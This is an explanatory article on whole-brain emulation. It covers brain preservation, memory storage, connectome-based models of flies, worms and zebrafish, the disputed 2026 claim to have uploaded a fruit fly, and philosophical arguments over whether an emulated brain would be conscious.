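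Aldehydes do not preserve everything. Electrical activity stops, and ions and many small molecules can drift away or wash out. Membrane fats need a separate treatment, usually with osmium. Some proteins change so much that labels no longer bind to them.

Fixed tissue also deteriorates slowly at room temperature. In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which adds cold storage to fixation. They pumped glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels of anaesthetised rabbits and pigs, gradually replaced much of the water in the brain with antifreeze, and cooled it to −135 °C. At that temperature the brain becomes a glass-like solid without forming ice crystals, which would tear the cells. After rewarming, electron microscope images showed intact synapses and fibres that looked traceable. The Brain Preservation Foundation awarded McIntyre's team a prize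 for a rabbit brain in 2016 and another for a pig brain in 2018.

The images are good evidence that the wiring can survive, at least when the procedure starts while blood is still flowing. After an ordinary death, blood vessels can become blocked and cells start to break down before anyone can pump in the fixative. No known method can reverse fixation. Some cryonics supporters hope that future doctors will revive a frozen body, but a person whose brain has been fixed would probably have to rely on uploading.

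### Whether memory survives in the structure

Long-term memories can survive a pause in the brain's electrical activity. During some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient to about 18 °C and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity temporarily stops. Patients usually wake with their old memories intact. Long-term memories must therefore have a lasting physical basis, and most research has looked for it in the synapses.

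In a 2015 experiment, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues gave mice a light-sensitive protein that gathered at recently strengthened synapses. After the mice learned to balance on a rotating rod, the researchers used light to shrink those synapses, and the mice lost much of the new skill. Shrinking synapses linked to a different task had no such effect. This is strong evidence that the memory of the skill depended on changes at the synapses strengthened while learning it.

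In the same year, Tomás Ryan and colleagues gave mice a mild shock in a particular box, then a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. The mice later showed little fear of the box, and the synapses of the neurons involved had not strengthened as they usually do. But when the researchers activated those neurons with light, the mice froze in fear. The researchers concluded that the memory might lie in which neurons connect to one another, with strong synapses needed only for ordinary recall. A connectome would suit this theory well, since it records connections better than their strengths.

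Other researchers suspect that part of memory lies inside cells. In 2018 Alexis Bédécarrats and colleagues took RNA from sea slugs that had received electric shocks and injected it into slugs that had not. The injected slugs then withdrew from touch for longer, as the shocked ones did. The effect was a general increase in sensitivity, which is much simpler than remembering an event. If human memories depended on such molecules, fixation might preserve the molecules, but an electron microscope would not record them.

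None of these experiments recovered a memory from preserved tissue, and neuroscientists disagree about how likely it is that this can be done. In 2015, Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco trained young roundworms to respond to a smell, cooled them to the same kind of glassy state, and revived them. The worms still responded, but they had received no aldehyde, and they were using their own memories after revival. For an upload, somebody would have to read the memory from the outside, which requires knowing which physical details encode it.

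### Scanning with nanoscale devices

Kurzweil's proposal to send nanobots through the capillaries would avoid cutting the brain. Nuno Martins, Robert Freitas and colleagues gave a more detailed version in a 2019 paper on connecting human brains to computer networks. Some of their devices would enter neurons and others would sit near synapses. Together they would send up to 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second out of the brain through very thin optical fibres.

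The devices would have to be extremely small. The neocortex, the outer layer of the human brain, has about 164 trillion synapses. If each synapse had its own device one micrometre across, the devices would take up about 160 cubic centimetres, or 14 percent of the brain's volume. Halving their width would reduce this to under 2 percent, but would leave each device an eighth of the space for its sensors, motor and power supply.

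The devices would also have to avoid overheating the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. If sending each bit took a trillionth of a joule, roughly what an efficient link between computer chips uses, sending 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second would take 60,000 watts. The devices would need to be about 3,000 times more efficient to give off no more heat than the brain does. No law of physics rules this out, but it is another unsolved engineering problem.

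A slow scan would send less data at a time, but a living brain changes during the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues note that synapses can change within minutes and that fibres grow and retract over days or weeks. A scan lasting a year would combine parts of the brain as they were at different times. The devices would have to track changes everywhere at once, or work fast enough that the changes didn't matter.

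All this requires fairly advanced nanotechnology. The machines would have to cross the blood-brain barrier, find their positions, and identify molecules without disturbing them. They would also have to keep working among proteins that stick to most surfaces, which was Jones's objection to nanoscale machines in the body. Neither CBN's tools nor the designed protein walkers are close to being able to do this.

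Taking apart a preserved brain, which the 2008 roadmap discusses, would be easier in some ways because the machines could work slowly on a cold, motionless object without having to keep anyone alive. Recording every atom would be impractical, since each 10-nanometre voxel contains about 100,000. At one byte per atom, a whole brain would need more than 7,000 times the world's estimated storage in 2025. The machines would therefore have to identify molecules as they went and record only the details that an emulation needs.

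## Computer models of brains and what they reproduce

A connectome maps the connections between neurons but doesn't specify how each neuron responds to its inputs, so researchers have to add rules for this to turn it into a running model. Most whole-brain models use very simple rules, yet one of these models predicts the results of many experiments on living flies.

### From a wiring map to a running model

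A resting neuron keeps a steady voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons push this voltage up or down, and if it passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike that affects the neurons downstream. The leaky integrate-and-fire model reduces this process to a few numbers. The model neuron adds up its inputs ("integrates"), and its voltage drifts back to the resting level when they stop ("leaks").

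Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied this model to 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map of a female fly's brain. The voltage of each neuron *i* follows the equation:

d*v*<sub>*i*</sub>/d*t* = [*g*<sub>*i*</sub> − (*v*<sub>*i*</sub> − *V*<sub>rest</sub>)] / *T*

Here *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is the neuron's voltage, *t* is time, and *V*<sub>rest</sub> is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts. *T* is 20 milliseconds and sets how quickly the voltage changes. The combined push from incoming signals is *g*<sub>*i*</sub>, also in millivolts. When another neuron *j* fires, the model waits 1.8 milliseconds and then adds an amount *w*<sub>*ji*</sub> to *g*<sub>*i*</sub>:

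*w*<sub>*ji*</sub> = ± (number of synapses from *j* to *i*) × *W*<sub>syn</sub>

The sign is positive if neuron *j* excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. *W*<sub>syn</sub> is the strength of a single synapse. The push then fades, losing about 63 percent of its size every 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 millivolts and does not respond to any input for 2.2 milliseconds.

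With these values, a spike that reaches a resting neuron through 100 synapses raises its voltage by about 4.3 millivolts, because the input fades before the voltage can fully respond. A single spike would need to arrive through about 160 synapses to make the neuron fire, so most neurons fire only when several inputs arrive close together.

The connectome supplies only some of these numbers:

| What the model needs | Where it came from |
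|---|---|
| Number of synapses between each pair of neurons | Counted in the connectome |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Predicted by software from the microscope images |
| Resting voltage, threshold, delays and other timings | Earlier measurements and models, with the same values for every neuron |
| Strength of one synapse, *W*<sub>syn</sub> | Fitted, at 0.275 millivolts |
| Gap junctions, hormones, neuropeptides, learning | Left out |

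The team chose *W*<sub>syn</sub> so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a feeding neuron to about 80 percent of its maximum rate. Real synapses differ in strength and delay, and real neurons differ in their electrical properties. For this reason, Mineault (2026) calls the connectome a partial but important set of constraints in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

### Feeding and grooming in the fly model

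A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, or feeding tube. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. When Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection weights, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100, so the response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They also compared the model with living flies whose neurons had been made to respond to light, switching on 106 types of neuron one at a time and watching for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would have no effect, four caused movement. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types. Always guessing "no effect" would have been right about 92, since only 14 types caused movement. The model's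 identification of 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm is more impressive than its overall score.

Some of the model's predictions were new. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar was very strong, and experiments confirmed this. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly. Recordings from living flies confirmed this difference, which was not evident from the synapse counts alone.

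Overall, 91 percent of the 164 predictions that the team could test were correct, or 84 percent without the 106-type experiment. One limitation is that the model's neurons are silent until stimulated, so switching on an inhibitory neuron has no effect if its target is already silent. This may be why the model missed an inhibitory neuron type that makes real flies extend the proboscis. The model also depends on the assumption that glutamate, a common neurotransmitter, always inhibits. When the team made it excitatory instead, the false alarm rate in the 106-type experiment rose from 1 percent to 16 percent.

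These results are strong evidence that wiring largely determines which neurons carry a simple response from a fly's senses to its muscles, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the fly's mental life. Each simulation lasted one second, and the team does not expect the model's exact firing rates to be accurate.

### Models of the worm

Computer models reproduce only some of the behavior of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which might seem the easiest animal to emulate because it has so few neurons and its connectome was mapped decades ago. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, combines models of ion channels, neurons and the body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it can reproduce basic crawling, but not the worm's ability to follow chemicals, find a comfortable temperature or learn. Its simulated neurons control the body, but the body sends no sensory signals back. A newer model,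 BAAIWorm (2024), reproduces some simple responses to sensory input and a realistic zigzag path.

The main difficulty is a lack of measurements. Researchers have recorded the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm borrows values from other species. Most of the worm's neurons probably don't fire spikes at all, which makes the integrate-and-fire model a poor fit. Many also communicate by releasing neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can spread beyond the synapse. In 2023, Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested.

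Another approach does not use the wiring. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict about the next 20 seconds of activity. This could be useful for forecasting, but it is simulation rather than emulation.

### Predicting a zebrafish's brain activity

Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) created *ZAPBench*, a standard test of such predictions for a vertebrate. They recorded 71,721 neurons in a six-day-old zebrafish larva for two hours while it watched nine kinds of moving or flashing patterns. The fish carried a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron, which let a microscope record activity across the whole brain about once every 0.9 seconds, too slowly to capture single spikes.

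A model receives about four seconds or four minutes of past activity and predicts the next half minute. Its score is the average difference between the predicted and recorded brightness of each neuron. The team trained the models on eight of the nine kinds of pattern and kept the ninth entirely for testing.

In the first results, most models did better than assuming each neuron would stay at its recent average. A second simple method replayed each neuron's usual response to the current pattern. With four seconds of context, only 53 of 120 runs beat this method at predicting half a minute ahead. Longer context helped, especially with predictions further ahead.

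Models that treated every neuron separately did about as well as similar ones that could combine information across neurons. A model can therefore score fairly well without capturing how neurons influence one another, which an emulation has to do. None of these first models used the fish's wiring. The finished connectome of the same fish should allow a direct test of how much knowing the wiring improves predictions.

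Nobody knows what score a perfect model would get. It would still make some errors, because synapses release their chemicals partly at random and the fish may notice smells or sounds that the experimenters don't control.

### The claim to have uploaded a fruit fly

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to upload people, released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean itself, and eating, alongside a flickering image of a brain. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then announced it as the first uploaded animal. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy" based only on its wiring, the sign of each connection, and integrate-and-fire neurons.

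Two days later, the company described how the system worked, in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had joined the brain model of Shiu and colleagues to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints that other researchers had built. The two parts exchange information in a loop:

1. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, the software switches on matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
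2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads a few chosen output neurons. Two control steering, one controls forward speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding.
4. Ready-made controllers turn these signals into movements of the body, which change what the fly senses next.

The controllers already contain the pattern of walking, because their makers trained them to imitate real flies. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and the system simulates none of them. More than 1,000 neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, but Eon's team used only a handful and manually set how strongly each affected the body. A separate model of the fly's visual system fed activity into the brain model, but Eon Systems called this activity somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on the simulated fly's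 behavior.

Andregg did not explain how the 91 percent was measured. The figure matches the share of correct predictions that Shiu and colleagues reported in 2024. If it came from there, it measures how often a brain model without a body correctly predicted the roles of particular neurons in feeding and grooming, not how often the virtual fly behaved like a real one.

Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had privately advised the company. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes his complaint that the company had ignored his most important advice, which was not to announce an upload "unless you had damn good evidence". In a public statement, Hayworth called the video misleading. He said the field still lacked measurements of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and a real fly upload was probably years or decades away.

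Other critics concentrated on the body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the demonstration, points out that a simple script could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the controllers would turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal step, which would hide mistakes in the brain model. The virtual world was also so simple that there might be only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

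Eon had already conceded much of this. Andregg's announcement said that the fly could not form long-term memories and that nobody had traced its motor neurons. The technical account said the results should not be treated as proof that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly", according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model instead.

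Andregg defended the word "upload" by telling The Verge that uploading has levels. But if any model with some real wiring counts as a partial upload, the 2024 brain model was already one before Eon gave it a body. The demonstration was useful engineering that joined existing models, and the company described it fairly in its technical account but not in its announcement.

### The digital sphinx

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington released a preprint, *The digital sphinx*, in which they made a virtual fly walk using a model of a worm's brain. They built a fixed network from the 302-neuron connectome of *C. elegans* and placed it between two artificial neural networks that could learn. One fed signals from the fly's body into the worm's neurons, and the other converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements.

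The researchers trained the outer networks by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that rewarded movements resembling those of a real fly. The simulated fly learned to walk, even though the worm's wiring evolved for crawling without legs. The researchers think a randomly connected network could have worked just as well, because all the learning took place in the artificial networks around the worm's wiring.

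Realistic behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a model's brain is realistic, at least if other parts of the model can learn the behaviour or already contain it. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to NeuroMechFly as Eon's model was. Without fuller details from Eon, he said, nobody could tell whether its model was more accurate than a random one.

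One weakness of the preprint, noted by its public reviewers, is that it did not test a random or shuffled network in place of the worm's. A reviewer suggested that the worm's wiring might have helped because it produces the rhythm of crawling, and walking is also rhythmic. Navigation by sight might be much harder to get from a worm's wiring. Another weakness is that the sphinx does not copy Eon's method exactly, since Eon says it chose the links between brain and body by hand.

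The 2024 fly study included a control with shuffled connection weights. Eon could have run the same comparison on its walking fly but did not.

In September 2026, after the release of the male fly connectome, similar demonstrations showed virtual flies apparently playing the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. According to Mineault, the maker of the *Beat Saber* fly said it had learned one song and couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained such flexible networks on top of the connectome that the connectome hardly mattered. The new map includes the nerve cord, so modellers can now try to replace the ready-made walking controllers with a fly's own wiring. Mineault considers a full loop from the senses to movement through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

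### Why different models can fit the same recording

Suppose two neurons, A and B, always fire together during an experiment and give a third neuron a combined push of 10 units. A and B might contribute 5 each, A might contribute all 10, or A might contribute 15 while B subtracts 5. All three versions match the recording perfectly, but if A later fires alone, they predict pushes of 5, 10 and 15 units respectively.

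The same problem is much larger in a whole brain. The zebrafish recording contains measurements of each neuron at 7,879 points in time. Even in a very simple model, in which each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of all the others' a moment earlier, each neuron would have more than 71,000 unknown weights. With so many more unknowns than measurements, a vast number of models would fit the recording equally well.

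A connectome rules out most possible connections, since a typical neuron has synapses with only a small fraction of the others, but it doesn't give the strength of the connections that remain. Shiu and colleagues cite studies of the worm and of a small circuit in the crustacean stomach in which the wiring limited how the circuit could work but did not fully determine it.

Some of this uncertainty is harmless. If someone doubled the strength of every synapse in the fly model and also doubled the gap between the resting voltage and the threshold, every spike would happen at the same time as before. An emulation can use any set of values that always gives the same result as the true set. The uncertainty is dangerous when different sets give the same results in the recorded situations but different results in new ones, which an uploaded person would constantly encounter.

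To tell such models apart, experimenters have to interfere with the brain, for example by activating A without B. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend doing this systematically across small nervous systems to measure how strongly each neuron affects the others.

### Learning, neuromodulators and glia

A model with fixed synapses can't learn. It might reproduce a brain's response to the next second of input, but an upload whose synapses never changed would probably be unable to form lasting memories. To add learning, modellers need rules for how each kind of synapse changes with experience, and a connectome doesn't contain these rules.

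Neuromodulators are chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. They help explain why a hungry fly reacts to sugar differently from one that has just eaten. In the fly model, a neuron type called Usnea appeared unimportant for feeding, but silencing it in real flies reduces feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea worked through neuropeptides, which can act as neuromodulators. When they blocked a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

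The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have identified 461 neuropeptide-receptor pairs. A full model would need to track where each substance spreads and which neurons can detect it. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the neuromodulators known in the most-studied animals.

Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, remove used neurotransmitters and help control the chemicals around neurons. Their effect on computation is poorly understood. A modeller might be able to represent them with a few average values, or might have to simulate them in detail. One way to find out would be to add them to a model of a small animal and see whether the model's predictions improve.

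### Tests of a faithful emulation

The Carboncopies Foundation argues that an emulation should pass tests of correspondence, which check whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as the animal's. An emulated fly would not score higher on these tests for finding food faster than a real fly. One pattern to compare is in the ring of neurons that a fly uses as a compass, where activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. A faithful emulation should show the same movement, even when the fly isn't performing a task.

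**Held-out activity.** The model should predict recordings that its makers didn't use to fit it, preferably from a situation not represented in the fitting data. Its score should be compared with those of a model with shuffled wiring and a simple average. If either does equally well, the connectome has not improved the prediction. A second recording of the same animal in the same situation would help show how much of the remaining error is natural variation.

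**Response to interference.** The model should predict what happens when experimenters silence or stimulate particular neurons. This is a stricter test than fitting a recording, because models that fit the same recording for different reasons will often make different predictions. The 2024 fly model has done best on this test. Experiments confirmed five of the six neuron types it predicted were necessary for a thirsty fly's response to water, and four of the five it predicted were unnecessary.

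If an animal and its emulation have the same experience, learning should change them in the same way. The fly model can't be tested for this because its synapses are fixed.

An upload would also have to match one particular individual. Researchers could train a fly to avoid a smell, map its brain, and check whether the emulation avoided the same smell while emulations of untrained flies did not.

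These tests would be hard to apply to people. Nobody can record most of the neurons in a human brain, and few experimenters would be allowed to silence them. The makers of a human upload would have to rely mostly on behaviour, partial recordings, and confidence that the same method had worked in animals.

### Hardware and data

Computers can already run a simplified model with as many neurons as a human brain. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Simulating one second of brain activity took about two minutes.

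Researchers built one simulation the size of a human brain by inferring its wiring from an MRI scan. Each point in such a scan typically covers a cubic millimetre or more, which contains thousands of neurons, so the scan can suggest how strongly two regions connect but not which neuron connects to which. The simulation therefore doesn't reproduce the detailed wiring of any person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe human-scale runs as feasibility tests.

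They estimate that each neuron in a mouse model needs between 0.3 million and 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A whole mouse brain would need about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second, which one advanced GPU can provide, and one to two terabytes of memory, which would take four to seven GPUs with 288 gigabytes each. If human neurons needed the same amounts, the totals for 86 billion would be:

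- 2.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 3.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> calculations a second
- 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory, or about 4,500 to 9,000 GPUs

Fudan's simulation used more GPUs than this and still ran far slower than real time. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the connections that carry spikes between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of raw calculating power. A model that included the chemistry inside each synapse could need vastly more of all three, so the estimates hold only if fairly simple model neurons are enough.

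Faster hardware would not supply the measurements that brain emulation lacks. An emulation running at 1/120 of real speed would still be an emulation, but no human connectome exists to load into it. Even in small animals, researchers rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same individual, and when they do, they usually lack the molecular details.

For large brains, Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how structure relates to activity in worms, flies and zebrafish, then using this to infer how a mammal's neurons behave from their structure alone. This may work if the same rules apply across species. One reason for doubt, Mineault notes, is that wiring is similar from fly to fly and accounts for much of what a fly's brain does, while more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex.

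## Arguments over whether an emulated brain would be conscious

An emulation that behaves and processes information as a human brain does could pass every accuracy test in the previous section and still leave open whether it had any experiences. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1974 that for a conscious organism, "there is something it is like to be that organism". Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of coffee or the pain of a headache, qualia.

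Whether a conscious emulation would also be the person whose brain it copied is a separate question, as *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out.

### The functionalist case

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, and not by the material that fills the role. Pain, for example, is the state that injury usually causes and that leads to distress and avoidance. Applied to emulations, the argument is short:

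1. The causal roles of a system's states determine whether it is conscious and what it experiences.
2. A faithful emulation has states with the same causal roles as those in the brain.
3. The emulation therefore has the same experiences.

Most of the dispute is about the first step, a version of which David Chalmers defends in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He specifies a system's functional organisation by its components, their possible states, and how each component's next state depends on the others and on outside inputs. He argues that any system with the same organisation as a conscious brain, in enough detail to determine all its behaviour, has the same experiences. He accepts that a functional copy with no experience is conceivable, but thinks the laws of nature rule it out.

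His main argument imagines gradually replacing a person's brain:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a conscious brain has the same functional organisation but no experience.
2. A surgeon replaces the person's neurons one at a time with chips. Each chip responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, until only chips remain.
3. The organisation never changes, so the person never says or notices anything different.
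4. Since the person starts with rich experience and ends with none, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
5. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature has jumps like that.
6. If it faded, someone halfway through might watch a basketball game and see only pale pink, yet sincerely believe the players' shirts were bright red. This person would reason perfectly well but be wrong about almost every experience.
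7. Both outcomes are implausible, so the silicon copy is probably conscious.

The argument depends mostly on step 6, which assumes that a conscious person whose reasoning is unimpaired can't be so badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers calls the result a plausibility argument, not a proof.

The chips in this story are physically separate, whereas an emulation might be a program running on a few processors. Chalmers extends the argument to such cases by replacing the neurons with tiny people, who gradually take over one another's jobs and keep written records of each neuron's state. Eventually one person does all the work, updating the records much as a processor updates a stored list of numbers.

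A second argument concerns what the copy experiences. Suppose red things look blue to the silicon copy. There must then be some stage at which replacing at most a tenth of the brain changes the experience noticeably. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that part as a backup circuit with a switch. Each flip would change red to blue or back again while the person looked at an apple and noticed nothing. Chalmers adds that if such changes were possible, they might be happening to everyone all the time, because the molecules in a brain constantly change while its organisation stays the same. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance!*, object that this argument equivocates. Chalmers himself now considers the fading argument stronger.

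### Objections to gradual replacement

The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who goes blind as chips replace their neurons. The patient wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that some process in the brain would have to produce the panic and the wish to cry out. He argues that the remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done without the chips, so there is nowhere for the new thoughts to occur.

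People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some blind patients, for example, insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is impaired, while the halfway patient's is not. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports the philosopher Ned Block's reply that if the halfway patient's beliefs no longer match their experiences, their introspection has failed, which could count as an impairment. Chalmers can call the patient healthy only by assuming that health depends on functional organisation alone, which is close to the point in dispute.

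Opponents of functionalism already distrust a full silicon copy's reports of having experiences. Chalmers therefore needs a reason to give more weight to the reports of a patient whose brain is only half silicon. Although the patient is conscious and the copy supposedly isn't, being conscious doesn't guarantee accurate introspection. The premise in step 6 generalises from ordinary brains, and nobody knows whether it holds for the patient's.

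Mogensen replies that experience need neither fade nor vanish suddenly. Mogensen supposes that watching the game consists of a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that only brain activity can be conscious. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but whether it still counts as *brain* activity becomes less clear. There is no exact chip at which the brain stops being a brain, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Halfway through, it would be indeterminate whether the patient was having the original vivid experience or none at all, but the patient would never definitely see pale pink.

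This reply avoids both outcomes that Chalmers considers implausible, but it implies that if the halfway patient complained of a headache, there might be no fact about whether anything hurt. It also assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and depends on patterns across the whole brain, and Mogensen acknowledges that both assumptions are controversial.

Other critics doubt that anyone could make the chips. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth gives two examples of functions that would be hard to copy. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some neurons appear to fire to protect themselves from harmful by-products of metabolism, so a chip that copied their firing might need a metabolism of its own.

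Chalmers's principle can be true even if this objection is correct, because it covers only systems with the same organisation. If silicon can't reproduce what neurons do, the principle doesn't apply to silicon. The objection could still matter a great deal for uploading, since an emulation that left out an important process would not be a functional copy. The fruit fly models described earlier leave out hormones, neuropeptides and learning, so Chalmers's argument gives no reason to think they have a fly's experiences.

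A complete emulation might avoid some of the practical difficulties, because its neurons would only have to exchange simulated chemicals with each other, whereas a chip in a living brain has to exchange real chemicals with neighbouring cells. Searle's best-known objection concerns whether simulated chemistry is enough for consciousness.

### Simulation and duplication

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for handling Chinese characters. The person's answers read like a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm does not make anyone wet. He argued that a machine with a mind would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, meaning its physical ability to produce a mind.

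Searle accepted that a machine other than a brain might think if it had causal powers equivalent to the brain's, but he didn't identify the powers that matter. He also thought it absurd that a suitably organised set of water pipes could be conscious. Chalmers replies that 100 billion neurons do produce consciousness, even though that seems just as strange.

The rainstorm comparison works because rain is made of water. But a simulated pocket calculator really adds, and Seth, who largely agrees with Searle, accepts that simulating a computational process can amount to carrying it out. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition. Some functionalists reply that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person, but Seth points out that this assumes a simulated person can feel.

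Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to make the dispute more precise by separating three relations between a computer and a brain:

- **External simulation:** an observer interprets the computer's states as standing for the brain's states, as a meteorologist interprets numbers as air pressure.
- **Implementation:** the computer's physical states change as the computation requires for every relevant input. A recording of a brain's activity doesn't qualify, because it can't respond to a new input.
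- **Intrinsic realisation:** the states in the computation are also real causal divisions within the machine, and not groupings that an observer has chosen.

If consciousness depends on a system's internal causal organisation, then a computer that intrinsically realised the same organisation as a brain would be conscious, even if people called it a simulation. Kanai and Ma don't claim to have shown that consciousness does depend on this, but they conclude that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must identify what it lacks. Proponents of integrated information theory and of biological views give different answers.

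### Integrated information theory

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience instead of behaviour. According to *Consciousness* (2014), it takes five features of experience as axioms and derives from them the properties a physical system must have to be conscious. One axiom is that experience is integrated, or unified. The corresponding measure, Φ (phi), is how much the causal power of the whole system exceeds that of its parts.

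If signals pass through a system in only one direction, its Φ is zero, even if it produces the same outputs as a system with feedback. A brain has dense feedback connections, so its Φ should be high. In a conventional computer, each transistor depends directly on only a few others. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch therefore expect the computer to count as many tiny systems, each with a very low Φ, whatever program it runs, including a perfect emulation of a brain.

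IIT doesn't require living tissue for consciousness. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as a person. If IIT is right, copying a mind's software to another computer would not copy its experience. An upload on an ordinary server would feel nothing, while the same brain rebuilt as a physical network of artificial neurons might be fully conscious.

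Replacing neurons with separately wired chips might preserve much of this causal structure. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, changes the thought experiment to remove that structure. Tiny devices take over from Tononi's neurons and send their signals to an outside computer, which simulates more and more of his brain. The final version, "Twin Tononi", behaves exactly as before and still insists that he is conscious. If he saw a scan showing that his biological neurons were inactive, he would presumably give up IIT before he doubted his own consciousness, even though IIT implies that he is not conscious.

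Shanahan then makes the process reversible. Experimenters switch Tononi from his biological brain to the computer, torture him, and switch him back. They then offer him $10,000 to let them do it again, this time erasing the memory before they switch him back. If the simulation feels nothing, he would earn the money without suffering, but Shanahan doubts that even the most committed supporter of IIT would accept.

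The refusal would be weak evidence against the theory, because someone who thought the simulation had only a 5 percent chance of suffering might reasonably turn the money down. Shanahan's point about self-knowledge is stronger. People don't measure their own Φ before saying that they are conscious, and the same chain of causes leads Tononi and his twin to say it. If a low Φ makes the twin's certainty worthless as evidence, it is hard to see why Tononi's own should count. A supporter of IIT can answer that Tononi has an experience to be certain about, while the twin only produces the words. That answer is consistent, but it means that experience makes no difference to what either of them says.

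Experiments on people haven't confirmed IIT either. In Scientific American, Koch describes a direct test of IIT against global workspace theory, which links consciousness to the sharing of information across the brain. The results were partly conflicting and didn't settle the dispute between the two theories. The test concerned which parts of the human brain support visual experience, so even a clear result in IIT's favor would have only indirectly supported what it implies about computers.

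### Biological views

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living things can be conscious, though not all of them need be. He starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors. Many of these predictions concern the body and help keep it alive, for example by regulating blood pressure and oxygen. Seth links them to emotions, which feel good or bad depending on how things are going for the organism.

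Each cell also maintains itself by continually rebuilding its own parts, which a computer doesn't do. Seth therefore suspects that consciousness depends on metabolism and self-repair, and that the brain's "software" is inseparable from the living material that runs it. He concedes in his essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that he has no "knock-down argument" and that his is a minority view, but he notes that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive.

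Another of his reasons for doubt concerns time. An algorithm is the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart, while a living brain has to act continuously to stay alive, and experience seems to flow. A functionalist could answer that an emulation's experience would run at the emulation's speed and would feel continuous because all its internal clocks would slow down together, though this again assumes that the emulation has experiences.

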